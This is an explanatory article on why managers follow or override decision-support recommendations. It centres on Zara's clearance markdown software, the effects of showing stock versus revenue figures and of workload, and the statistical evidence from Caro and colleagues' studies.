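# How the display of a recommendation and workload affect whether managers follow algorithms

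## Recommendations that a manager may refuse, and how following them is measured

A decision support system (DSS) is software that recommends a decision that a person may accept or change. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* gives the examples of delivery firms using these systems to plan routes and farmers using them to time their planting. Shops also use them to order stock and set prices. A typical pricing system uses past sales to forecast how many units customers will buy at each possible price. It then finds the price that should bring in the most revenue and displays it to a manager, who confirms it or enters another. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, prices its end-of-season stock this way.

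A manager's *adherence* is the share of recommendations she carries out unchanged. An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation. Both terms describe only behaviour. A manager who distrusts the software may still follow it because she has forty prices to set by noon. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude that builds up over time.

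Firms that install a decision support system (DSS) usually hope that managers will follow its recommendations, but managers often don't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time a year after they got it. Whether that was a failure depends on how often the experts were right, which the percentage doesn't measure. Researchers have studied possible causes of overriding, including the figures on the manager's screen and the number of decisions she has waiting.

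### Why a person keeps the last word

Unsupervised software sometimes sets absurd prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook whose price algorithms raised to $23 million by tracking other prices, and thousands of products that went on sale by mistake at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. An alarm for outlandish prices would catch both errors, so they hardly justify letting a manager change a recommended €20 to €15.

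A manager has a better reason to refuse a recommendation when she has *private information*, which is relevant information that the algorithm lacks. For example, she may have heard that roadworks will close the street outside her shop next week, which no sales history would show. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) presents a model of hiring in which the manager combines a recommendation with knowledge that the algorithm can never observe directly.

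People who have such knowledge do not always use it well. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's in the same proportion whether or not they know something the algorithm does not use. A firm can also draw on this knowledge without handing over the decision. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people only how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they know and it does not use.

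Some of the reasons for letting managers refuse recommendations are more about people than about information. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, write that Zara would not let their model dictate prices while some in the company doubted it, so there would have been no trial without a human veto. In lending or medicine, the expert is also responsible for the outcome, and policymakers often want a person to catch the software's mistakes.

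But a person with a veto can make decisions worse. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models a principal who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to an agent who knows more but may have different goals. Leaving it to the agent is best exactly when the principal would have made the same decision if she had seen the agent's information. When their goals differ, keeping a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than having no human involved. The argument from private information therefore also assumes that the manager shares the firm's goals, which is less certain in retail than it sounds.

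### An empty rack can be the worse result

Suppose a shop has 100 shirts left at the end of the season. At €20 it will sell 60 of them and take in €1,200. At €11 it will sell all 100 and take in €1,100. The shop has already paid for the shirts and cannot get that money back (a sunk cost, as Caro and Gallien point out about clearance stock generally), so the higher price is better even if the 40 unsold shirts bring in nothing. If a wholesaler pays €1 apiece for them, the difference in revenue grows from €100 to €140.

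If a manager's screen displays stock, it shows 60% sold at the higher price and 100% sold at €11, so €11 looks better. A price of €5 would look just as good as €11. Caro and Gallien note that a shop can always raise the fraction sold by cutting prices further, so that fraction alone is a poor guide to price. If the screen displays revenue instead, it shows €1,200 at the higher price and €1,100 at €11, so the higher price looks better.

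The two screens show the same shirts and the same recommendation, but differ in *framing*, the choice of figures, comparisons and wording used to present a recommendation. Framing works partly through *salience*, how strongly a figure draws attention, whatever its importance to the goal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that stock is naturally more salient than revenue because a manager can see and count it, whereas somebody has to compute or forecast revenue.

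A figure can also be prominent and still be of little use to the manager. She can't judge whether €1,200 is a good result for a rack of old shirts without a *reference point*, a value to compare it with, such as last year's €1,000.

Managers who want to clear stock may have a good reason. If the shop must pay €3 to get rid of each unsold shirt, the €20 price nets €1,080, which is less than the €11 price nets. The break-even disposal cost is €2.50 a shirt. Leftovers also take up space that new clothes could use. Caro and Gallien gave their model an optional limit on unsold stock for cases where disposal costs money. If the software leaves out such a cost, a manager who overrides it to empty the rack may be doing her job well. If there is no such cost, her override loses the shop €100.

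Managers may also override a recommendation out of habit. *Status quo bias* is a tendency to keep deciding the old way after a better way is available. A manager who has for years cut the price whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale may keep doing so, particularly if the new screen still shows stock first. In a log of decisions, her override looks the same as that of a colleague who knows about the roadworks.

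*Workload* is the number, complexity or pace of the decisions a person faces. Studies measure it differently; Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca count the separate prices a manager has to set within a product group. They explain that a manager with too many prices to think about might override more often, by falling back on the old rule of thumb, or less often, by relying on the software. She could do either without examining the recommendation.

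### Four outcomes, three managers

Adherence is easiest to understand in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to mark a shirt down this week. The advice is right or wrong, and the manager follows it or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. She decides correctly if she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and overriding right advice is *under-reliance*.

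Suppose the software issues 100 recommendations and 80 of them are right. Manager A follows all of them. Manager B follows 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Manager C also follows 75 but cannot tell which are wrong, so C overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate.

| | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong advice, followed (over-reliance) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
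| Right advice, overridden (under-reliance) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Adherence | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Right decisions | 80 | 85 | 65 |

An adherence rate alone therefore cannot show how well someone uses advice. B and C have the same rate but differ by 20 right decisions, and A has the highest rate but makes fewer right decisions than one of them and more than the other. The difference can be even larger. By the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues, a person who follows advice 75% of the time, when the advice is right 80% of the time, can make between 55 and 95 right decisions in 100.

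The arithmetic behind this is short. Compared with simply following the software, each override of wrong advice gains one right decision and each override of right advice loses one:

right decisions = right recommendations + wrong advice overridden − right advice overridden

For manager B that is 80 + 15 − 10 = 85. Overriding improves on the software's result only when more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. Since 20 recommendations are wrong, a manager who overrides more than 40 (adherence below 60%) will do worse than the software alone, even after catching all 20. If the software is right 90% of the time, this threshold rises to 80%.

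In practice, people can be rather bad at choosing which recommendations to override. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the software was right 67.4% of the time. In one version, participants followed 85.9% of the advice. They overrode right advice in 10.0% of all decisions and wrong advice in only 4.1%, so they were right 61.5% of the time, about six points below the software.

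Adherence is still a useful measure. If manager C followed 90% of the advice instead of 75%, with no improvement in judgement, C's expected score would rise from 65 to 74. The firm would benefit, but it should not conclude that C has learned to tell good advice from bad, because C is only overriding less often. In small samples, a manager can also beat the software by luck. If 7 of 10 recommendations are right, someone who overrides 3 at random beats the software about 18% of the time.

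The terms over-reliance and under-reliance can be confusing because researchers also apply them to totals. Schoeffer and colleagues define under-reliance as adherence below the software's accuracy, and over-reliance as adherence above it. By that definition manager B, with 75% adherence to software that is 80% accurate, only under-relies, although B also accepted 5 pieces of wrong advice. A manager with exactly 80% adherence would show neither problem, even if she followed all 20 wrong recommendations and refused 20 right ones. Counting case by case avoids hiding these errors. It is also the more common usage in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Of their 22 studies, 13 reported over-reliance in this sense, but only 8 reported under-reliance.

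### What a matching price leaves unknown

Overrides are harder to assess for prices than for yes-or-no decisions. If the software recommends €20 and the best price was €17, a manager who overrides to €11 has rejected wrong advice but chosen a price even further from the best one. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would need adjusting for choices with more than two options. The adherence rate also counts a small correction the same as a drastic one. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore record both whether the manager's price differs from the recommended one and the size of the gap as a share of the recommended price. A manager who sets €15 when the software recommends €20 deviates by 25%.

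Outside a laboratory, nobody finds out which decision was right. A shop that charges €11 for a shirt never learns what it would have earned by charging €20. Field researchers can observe adherence and revenue, but they can seldom sort individual decisions into the four outcomes.

Decisions that match the advice are also hard to interpret, because the manager may have given up her own price for the software's or may have had the same price in mind all along. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say they cannot tell which from their data, since they never see the price she would have set alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states more generally that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first decision and the advice already agree. An adherence rate of 60% could therefore reflect a good deal of influence from the software or almost none.

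The usual remedy is to make people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It lets researchers count how often people switch to the advice. When the decisions are numerical, researchers can also calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves from her first estimate towards the recommendation. If she first thinks of €20, sees a recommendation of €12 and settles on €16, she has moved halfway. However, people may cling to their first answer because they have committed to it, and, as Schoeffer and colleagues observe, many real decisions include no such first step. A manager setting prices, for example, sees the recommended price as soon as she opens her screen.

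All of these measures assume a definite recommendation that a person can accept or refuse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that conversations with language models often lack one. If someone accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its conclusion, the measures in the table above cannot classify the response as following or overriding the chatbot.

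### Where the evidence comes from

Company records of recommended and final decisions show how often experienced managers override recommendations and in what circumstances, but anything else that differs between those circumstances may be the cause. When a firm changes a live system, for example by adding a figure to the screen, researchers can compare how behaviour changes among the managers affected and among those whose screen stayed the same. This isolates the effect of the change if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. In a field experiment, researchers and the firm decide in advance which shops, products or people get the new treatment, so they can measure its effect on actual decisions with money at stake, though the result may hold only for that firm. A laboratory experiment can vary one thing at a time and compare decisions with a known right answer, so researchers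 can count all four outcomes, but the participants usually do not make such decisions for a living. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

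## What Zara's managers did with markdown recommendations

After a trial in which recommended prices raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, Zara gave the software to its country managers and expected them to follow its recommendations voluntarily, but they often didn't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared the recommended prices with the prices that managers confirmed in seven clearance sales. Their main analysis covers the first sale, of fall-winter 2010 clothes, which took place before Zara changed what the screen displayed.

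### How a clearance sale works

Zara holds a clearance sale after each of its two seasons, starting in early January and around the end of June. In each country, the country manager sets the prices for every shop, usually once a week and with advice from a small pricing committee. The sale lasts two or three months, after which Zara collects the unsold stock and sells it to wholesalers, sometimes by weight.

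Zara sorts garments into groups such as basic skirts or men's knitwear, each with between 20 and 350 designs. Designs that had the same full price form a cluster, and clusters that share a clearance price form a *category*. Caro and Gallien give the example of skirts that cost €19.99, €24.99, €29.99 and €35.99 during the season. The manager might put the cheapest cluster into one category at €9.99 and the other three into a second category at €19.99. Every week she decides for each category, rather than each design, whether to cut the price and by how much.

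Zara restricts these decisions. A clearance price can never rise, and skirts that cost more during the season can never become cheaper than the others. Clusters that reach the same price must stay together for the rest of the sale, so merging two clusters permanently leaves the manager with one fewer price to set each week. Zara also has a practical reason to keep the number of prices down, because shop staff must find each garment and stick a new price on its tag.

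### The old rule

Before the software arrived, managers worked from a weekly report that listed each category's stock and recent sales, along with two ratios that Zara called *rotation* and *success*. Rotation is the remaining stock divided by the current rate of sale, which gives the time until the category runs out. Success is the share of the initial stock already sold, and managers usually aimed for 90% or more by the end of the sale.

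According to Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, managers generally cut a price when stock was selling too slowly to clear by the end of the sale, or when they wanted to merge two categories. Caro and Gallien write that managers worked under considerable time pressure without explicit guidelines, relying on experience and conversations with colleagues.

Suppose a category has 900 skirts left with five weeks to go, and sells 150 a week at €20. The stock would last six weeks at that rate, so the old rule calls for a markdown now. If the next permitted price is €15, the skirts can bring in at most €13,500, even if they all sell. At €20, Zara would sell 750 in the five weeks and take €15,000. The rule compares how long the stock will last with how much time is left, without estimating how much money a markdown would bring in.

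### From a forecast to a recommended price

The software starts each week with a forecast of demand at every permitted price. In simplified form, Caro and Gallien's formula is:

demand = base demand × (stock ÷ display minimum)^a × (price ÷ full price)^e

The base demand depends on how many pieces Zara originally bought, how long ago the design reached the shops and how well it sold in the previous week. The stock term applies only when stock falls below the minimum for a decent display, because the last few pieces of a design tend to be ones nobody wanted. The exponent *e* is the price elasticity, which measures how strongly customers respond to a discount. With an elasticity of −2.4, for example, cutting the price of the skirts from €20 to €15 would double demand to 300 a week.

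The elasticity is hard to estimate because Zara hardly ever discounts during the season, so when a sale begins there is almost no evidence of how customers will respond to lower prices on that season's clothes. In the first week, the software therefore uses elasticities from past sales, which it corrects as new results arrive. From the third week on, it gives the most recent week's results 85% of the weight.

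The next step is to choose prices for all the remaining weeks together, because a markdown today changes how much stock is left to sell later. Caro and Gallien set this up as a dynamic program, a method that works backwards from the end of a sequence of decisions. Without the details, it is:

value of the stock now = the highest possible total of (revenue this week + expected value of the remaining stock next week)

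After the last week, any leftover stock is worth only what the wholesalers will pay. If the skirts can be priced only at €20 or €15, the best plan is to keep the price at €20 for four weeks and cut it to €15 in the fifth. That sells 600 skirts at €20 and 300 at €15, for €16,500. Following the old rule would mean cutting the price four weeks earlier and earning €3,000 less.

The full dynamic program was too large to be practical, so Caro and Gallien replaced uncertain future sales with their expected values. Commercial software could usually solve this simpler problem in a few minutes. The software calculates prices for the whole sale, but Zara uses only those for the current week. A week later, the software recalculates prices using the actual sales.

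A recommended price is the best price only if the forecast is right. In the trial, weekly forecasts missed actual sales by about 24% on average, which Caro and Gallien consider similar to the error at other retailers. The forecasts also used a single price elasticity for all designs in a group within a country, and did not account for the possibility that a cheap skirt takes customers away from another skirt. A manager could therefore have good reason to doubt a particular recommendation even if the software set better prices overall.

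### The trial in Belgium and Ireland

The two papers give different dates for the trial. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca date it to the spring-summer 2008 season. Caro and Gallien, who ran it, write that it lasted from January to March 2009 and cleared stock from the fall-winter 2008 season in Belgium and Ireland. Their published abstract gives the same season and countries, so their date is almost certainly correct. "2008" refers to the season of the clothes, which were on sale in early 2009. By the same calendar, the sale that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call winter 2010 would have begun in January 2011.

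Zara's women's section has 20 product groups. In Belgium, the software recommended prices for groups 1 to 12, which are more classic, and managers priced groups 13 to 20 the old way. In Ireland, it was the other way round. Seven other European countries used the old process for all 20 groups and served as a baseline.

Caro and Gallien measured the share of the stock's full-price value that Zara recovered. In the baseline countries, groups 1 to 12 recovered 2.2 percentage points less than groups 13 to 20. In Belgium, where groups 1 to 12 used the software, those groups recovered 0.5 points more than the others, so the software appears to have raised their share by 2.7 points. In Ireland, where groups 13 to 20 used it, groups 1 to 12 recovered 4.8 points less, which implies that the software raised the share for groups 13 to 20 by 2.6 points.

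The published gain is slightly higher because Caro and Gallien left out one Irish group in which managers had mostly rejected the recommendations. This raised the Irish figure to 3.1 percentage points and the average for the two countries to 2.9. Zara has historically recovered about 50% of full-price value, so 2.9 points is a revenue gain of 5.8%. Including the group reduces the gain to 5.3%. *Clearance pricing optimization at Zara* (Carboni Borrasé, 2009), a thesis on building and testing the system, also reports a gain of about 6%, but in profits.

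The evidence is stronger for Belgium than for Ireland. Caro and Gallien repeated the calculation for 2007, when no country used the software. In Ireland, groups 13 to 20 were already 2.3 points ahead of what the baseline countries would predict, nearly as much as the 2.6 points credited to the software a year later, though the 2007 gap narrowly missed statistical significance. In Belgium, the 2007 gap was 1.7 points in the opposite direction from the later gain, so an existing advantage cannot explain it.

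The trial also showed that the software could raise revenue while leaving more clothes unsold. Irish shops sold 80.3% of the stock in the groups where they used it, while Belgian shops sold 89.9% of the stock in the same groups under the old process. A manager who aimed to sell 90% of the stock would have been unhappy with the Irish figure. But the software did not always recommend higher prices. In the groups where Belgian shops used it, it cut prices a little faster than the old process in the first weeks, and those shops sold more of their stock than the Irish shops did.

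Managers followed most of the recommendations during the trial. When the recommended price differed from the manual one, the pricing committee and the country manager discussed which to use. They sometimes lost confidence in the software after a bad forecast. For one product group in Ireland, they chose their own prices for a week, and the software's forecast of sales at those prices was 35% too high. They concluded that the software recommended high prices because it overestimated demand, and in the following weeks they used their own prices whenever the two differed.

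### Winter 2010

Zara then introduced the software country by country. By mid-2011, Caro and Gallien were describing it as the company's standard markdown tool, but managers didn't necessarily accept its prices.

In own-store countries, Zara owns all or nearly all the shops, and managers at its headquarters in Spain set the prices. These managers had to use the software but could override it. In franchise countries, another company owns the shops and sets the prices, with support from a representative at Zara's headquarters. Franchise managers could use the software or ignore it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca write that managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated, so in theory their goal matched the software's objective.

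The new screen looked much like the old report, with stock, rotation and success still prominent. It added a recommended price for each category and a revenue forecast. When a manager entered a different price, the software recalculated the forecast. A manager who checked the forecast and believed it could estimate how much revenue she would lose by overriding the recommendation.

The winter 2010 data of Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cover 34 own-store countries and 22 franchise countries.

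| Manager's decision | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Most overrides were deeper markdowns than the software recommended, at 72% in franchise countries and 58% in own-store countries. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Across all countries, the median recommended markdown was zero and the median chosen markdown was 19.9%. The averages were much closer, at 14.2% and 17.7%, because the software recommended large cuts for some categories and none for most.

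The overrides that raised prices may fit the old rule, though they don't fit a simple desperation to clear stock. The old rule gave a manager no reason to cut the price of skirts that would sell out in time anyway. If the software recommended a markdown early in the sale, as it did in Belgium, a manager following the old rule would have refused it.

The overrides were also fairly large. The average gap between the confirmed and the recommended price was 11.6% in own-store countries and 17.2% in franchise countries, but those averages include decisions with no gap. Among overrides alone, the average works out at about 30% in own-store countries and 32% in franchise countries. Zara uses only a short list of prices ending in .99, so even a one-step change can be large in percentage terms. Moving down from €19.99 to €14.99, for example, is a 25% change.

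Most of these managers were also new to the software. The median manager had used it in only one sale. Some of the low adherence may have come from unfamiliarity that would have worn off without any change to the system.

### Which recommendations managers overrode

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca next examined whether managers overrode recommendations more often when stock was selling slowly and when they had more prices to set. They used a two-step Heckman regression. The first step estimates how the features of a decision relate to the probability of an override. The second uses only the overrides to estimate how those features relate to the gap between the recommended price and the manager's price.

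The second step needs a correction because overrides are not a random sample of decisions. A manager may dislike a recommendation for a reason that the data do not record. The stronger that reason is, the more likely she is to override the recommendation, and the further she will probably move from the recommended price. If a category is selling well and she overrides anyway, her hidden reason was probably strong. A regression on overrides alone would therefore mix up the effect of good sales with the effect of hidden reasons. The Heckman method uses the first step to estimate how strong the hidden reasons were on average, and includes that estimate as an extra variable in the second step.

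The measure of slow stock is the week in which a category would run out if it kept selling at last week's rate. For example, a category in week 3 with 600 skirts left and sales of 100 a week would run out in week 9. This measure closely resembles the rotation figure on the managers' screens. The measure of workload is the number of categories in the product group compared with the average number for that week of the sale. The comparison is needed because categories can merge but never split, so the raw number falls over time.

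The regression also allows for constant differences between countries, between product groups and between weeks. A manager who overrode everything, for example, would not by herself make slow stock look important. The estimates are:

| | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of an override | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| One more week to sell out: probability of an override | +0.91 points | +0.98 points |
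| One more week to sell out: size of override | +1.25 points | +0.90 points |
| One more category: probability of an override | +2.64 points | −1.50 points |
| One more category: size of override | +2.62 points | −0.87 points (not significant) |

Managers were slightly more likely to override a category's recommended price for each extra week its stock was expected to last. If the effect is roughly constant, a category due to run out ten weeks later than another was about 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to have its price overridden. The result is similar in both types of country and is what one would expect if managers were still using the old rule.

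Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also express these effects as percentages of the average deviation, which was 11.6%. They therefore describe the 1.25 points in own-store countries as a 10.8% increase in the size of deviations. But that average includes all the recommendations that managers followed, where the deviation was zero. Compared with the average override of about 30%, the increase is closer to 4%, and their figure of 22.6% for an extra category becomes about 9%.

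The estimates for the size of overrides are less reliable than those for their probability. Researchers using this method normally look for a variable that affects whether a manager overrides but not by how much, which helps to separate the two steps. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had no such variable and used the same ones in both steps, so the correction depends entirely on the curvature of a mathematical function. If that function is nearly straight over the range of the data, the correction is hard to distinguish from the effects it is supposed to correct. They checked for this, found a fair amount of variation in own-store countries and a great deal in franchises, and concluded that the problem was mild at most.

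The results call for more caution because the model estimates an almost perfect correlation between the hidden reasons for overriding and the hidden reasons for moving a long way. The estimate is 1.000, the highest possible value, in own-store countries and 0.982 in franchise countries. Taken literally, the own-store estimate means that whatever unrecorded reason made a manager override also fully determined how much further than expected she went. Perhaps managers made a single decision about how far to move, and kept the recommended price when the difference seemed too small to bother with. Or the two-step model may fit the data badly. Neither possibility affects the probabilities much, because the method estimates them first, without the correction.

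### Why more prices had opposite effects

At the start of the winter 2010 sale, the data contain more than 200 categories across the 20 product groups. When they had more prices to set, own-store managers seemed to return to the old rule, while franchise managers seemed to rely more on the software, though the evidence for the franchises is weak. A single estimate for all countries, 1.27 points more overriding for each extra category, hides this difference. The UCLA Anderson Review summary, based on an earlier draft, reports that more categories meant more overriding and does not mention the franchises.

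Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point to the shared headquarters as a possible explanation for the own-store managers' behavior. Managers there could compare themselves with colleagues and might have felt they should prove their worth when the work became difficult. Franchise managers worked separately and could hand a difficult problem to the software without anyone watching. They may also have understood that the software was meant for complicated pricing problems.

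Both explanations are plausible but untested. The data don't measure how much managers compared themselves with one another or what they thought the software was for. Own-store and franchise countries also differ in other ways that could matter. For instance, only one group of managers had to use the software, and the two groups worked for different companies.

The franchise result may have an explanation other than delegation. When managers overrode the software, they typically ended up with one category fewer than it recommended. A franchise manager who had followed the recommendations for skirts since the start of the sale would therefore tend to have more skirt categories left than one who had been merging them. If she kept following the recommendations, the data would show many categories and few overrides together, even if the number of categories did not affect her decisions. The same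 process would hide some of the effect in own-store countries, so it cannot explain the increase in overriding there.

The franchise estimate would lose significance at the 5% level if its standard error were about 15% larger, and the standard error may well be too small. The data include thousands of decisions from the 22 franchise countries, but a manager's decision about skirts one week is hardly independent of her decision about skirts the week before. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca account for such dependence within countries in their analysis of the later changes to the screen, but do not report doing so here. They appropriately call the franchise effect a "weak tendency" in their abstract.

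The own-store estimate is much stronger, though it may not show what happens when a manager is busy. The number of skirt categories measures how complicated the skirts are to price. It is a poor measure of her total work, because one more skirt category adds a single price to a list of perhaps 200. More categories also give her more opportunities to merge them, which was part of the old rule. An own-store manager could therefore override more often in a complicated group because she liked a tidy price list, even if she wasn't overloaded. Laboratory experiments can separate these possibilities by changing the load directly.

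### What managers may have known about slow sellers

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca interpret the effect of slow stock as a sign that inventory was more salient to managers than revenue. They add that the overrides resembled the old rule, with deeper markdowns and fewer categories than the software recommended. But slow stock wasn't randomly assigned to managers, and categories that sell slowly may differ in ways that give a manager good reason to override.

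A manager may know why the skirts aren't selling, for example that customers dislike the fabric and a small discount won't change their minds. The software would account for the poor sales but apply the same price elasticity to these skirts as to every other skirt in the group. A manager with this knowledge might cut the price as sharply as one preoccupied with stock, and we couldn't tell from the regression which reason led to the cut. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca believe that managers had such private information in only a few instances, but they did not measure how often.

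Slow sales also show managers that the software's forecast was wrong. If a category sells fewer pieces than forecast this week, its expected run-out date moves back, and the manager may distrust the next recommendation, as managers did with the Irish group in the trial. Her distrust would produce the same pattern in the data even if she cared only about revenue. A regression that included the previous week's forecast error might help to distinguish distrust from a fixation on stock.

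Some merging may have had a practical purpose too. Under the old process, managers often merged categories late in the sale, when too few pieces remained to justify a separate price display. Caro and Gallien's model could require a minimum amount of stock for each price, but they usually dropped that requirement in the final weeks. Half of the categories in winter 2010 began the sale with 228 pieces or fewer for an entire country, so by the last weeks a manager might reasonably have decided that a category had too few pieces left for its own sign. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that merging faster brought no benefit because Zara fixes the length of the sale in advance, but that doesn't settle whether it saved shop space or staff time.

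The trial still gives some reason to think that many overrides were mistakes. The software earned more than the old process overall, especially in Belgium, so managers who returned to the old process probably lost revenue on average. But an average gain across whole product groups does not show whether managers were right to override the software on the slowest skirts. The regressions do not include revenue, so they cannot show which overrides lost money. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* states that managers who deviated more often achieved less revenue. But this compares managers in different countries, and weak demand in a country could easily cause both low revenue and the slow sales that lead managers to override.

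Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca write that the role of particular biases "cannot be proven, just hypothesized" from records of this kind. They acknowledge that they could not control the conditions in which managers set prices, and that their control variables can rule out only some of the other explanations. IESE Insight's explanation for the low adherence, "Human biases kicked in," is less cautious.

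## What happened when Zara's screen showed revenue

After the winter 2010 sale, Zara tried to raise adherence by changing what the software displayed. It added new figures to the screen in two steps, a year apart, without changing how the software chose prices. The idea was that managers who could see revenue would stop pricing to clear stock.

### The new figures

The first addition was a number that Zara calls *Y*, its main measure of how well a clearance sale has gone:

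Y = 100 × clearance revenue so far ÷ value of the initial stock at full price

Y is the same share of full-price value that Caro and Gallien used to judge the trial in Belgium and Ireland. The initial stock doesn't change during a sale, so the prices that bring in the most revenue also give the highest Y. From the summer 2011 sale on, managers could see their Y to date for every product group.

In summer 2012, Zara added a comparison with the manager's own Y for the same group in the same week of the previous year. The screen also showed the final result of that earlier sale.

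In an invented example, a manager's knitwear was worth €200,000 at full price when the sale began. After three weeks she has taken €70,000, so her Y is 35. On the 2011 screen she sees the 35 and has little idea whether it is good. On the 2012 screen she sees it beside last year's 31 for the same week and last year's final figure of 48. She is four points ahead of last year, which is worth €8,000.

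Zara kept the old figures on the screen. In the screenshot that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca publish, the stock and sales reports still fill the top, and Y is in the bottom right corner. This case therefore doesn't show what managers would have done if Zara had removed or shrunk the stock figures.

Y to date can also mislead a manager, because the quickest way to take money early in a sale is often to cut prices early. Take the 900 skirts from the earlier example, which sell 150 a week at €20 and 300 a week at €15. If their full price was €30 and the sale lasts five weeks, Y develops like this:

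| Y at the end of week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to €15 at once | 17 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep €20, cut to €15 in week 5 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 61 |

The manager who keeps the higher price is behind for four weeks but finishes 11 points ahead. If she had cut early the year before, the new comparison would make her better pricing look worse until the final week. The software's revenue forecast, also on the screen, would have correctly supported keeping the higher price. The 2012 screen therefore gave managers a way to judge their revenue, but it wasn't always a good way to judge the current week's price.

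### Franchises compared with own stores

Zara changed the screen for every manager at the same time, so no group kept the old one. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Adherence in franchise countries rises from 50% to 62%, a change of 12 points.
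2. Adherence in own-store countries rises from 62% to 64%, a change of 2 points.
3. The 2 points stand for whatever would have happened to everyone anyway, such as growing familiarity with the software. The estimated effect on franchises is 12 − 2 = 10 points.

The third step works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new screen, an assumption researchers call *parallel trends*.

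Franchises were the treated group because their managers had no part in designing the changes, had the lowest adherence and were the people Zara mostly wanted to reach. Own-store managers had given feedback on the screen and helped improve it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they were already taking Y into account before it appeared there, so they learned less from the first change.

The data cover seven sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. For each sale, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca calculated the share of recommendations each manager followed in each product group, which gave them 10,431 observations. One version of their regression adjusts for the manager's experience with the software and the number of shops in the country. Another also allows for constant differences between countries, between product groups and between sales.

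The data include only one sale before the first change, which is too few to check whether the two groups were on parallel trends. The evidence for parallel trends is stronger for the second change, because three sales came before it and average adherence stayed roughly flat in both groups from the first of these to the second, despite the introduction of Y.

### Adherence rose after the second change

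Showing Y alone had no significant effect. The estimates are 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5. After Zara added the previous year's Y, franchise adherence rose by 9.4 to 9.6 points more than own-store adherence. This brought franchises, which had followed 46.4% of recommendations in winter 2010, to about the own-store level. Average adherence was still below 70%.

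*E-Companion to Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, also looked at the most typical override, in which a manager cut a price that the software recommended leaving alone. After the second change, franchise managers became about 21 points less likely to do this, relative to own-store managers.

This drop seems large enough to account for the whole rise in adherence. The median recommended markdown in winter 2010 was zero, so at least half of all recommendations were to leave the price alone. Clearance prices can't go up, so a manager who didn't follow such a recommendation had to cut the price. If the proportion was similar in franchises in 2012, 21 points fewer cuts on half the decisions would raise overall adherence by more than 10 points. Franchise managers apparently learned to leave prices alone when the software advised it, and accepted its recommended markdowns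 about as often as before.

This is roughly what would happen if the new figures had weakened the old rule of marking down whatever looked likely to be left over after the sale. It would also happen if franchise managers had simply become less inclined to change their prices.

### A comparison group with the same new screen

In a difference-in-differences study, the standard comparison group doesn't receive the treatment in either period, according to a review by Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues. But Zara's own-store managers received both changes, which they had asked for. The 9.4 to 9.6 points therefore measure how much more adherence changed in franchises than in own stores. If the 2012 comparison also raised own-store adherence by, for example, 3 points, its effect on franchises was about 12.5 points.

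Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also make this point, and say it may make their estimates too low. But the estimates could also be too high, because anything else that happened to franchises around summer 2012 would count as an effect of the screen. For example, Zara's headquarters might have offered them more help, or a franchise company might have told its managers to start using the software properly. Some of these companies operated in several countries, so a decision at a few of them could have changed the average a lot. The statistical tests treat each country as independent of the others, so they would understate that uncertainty.

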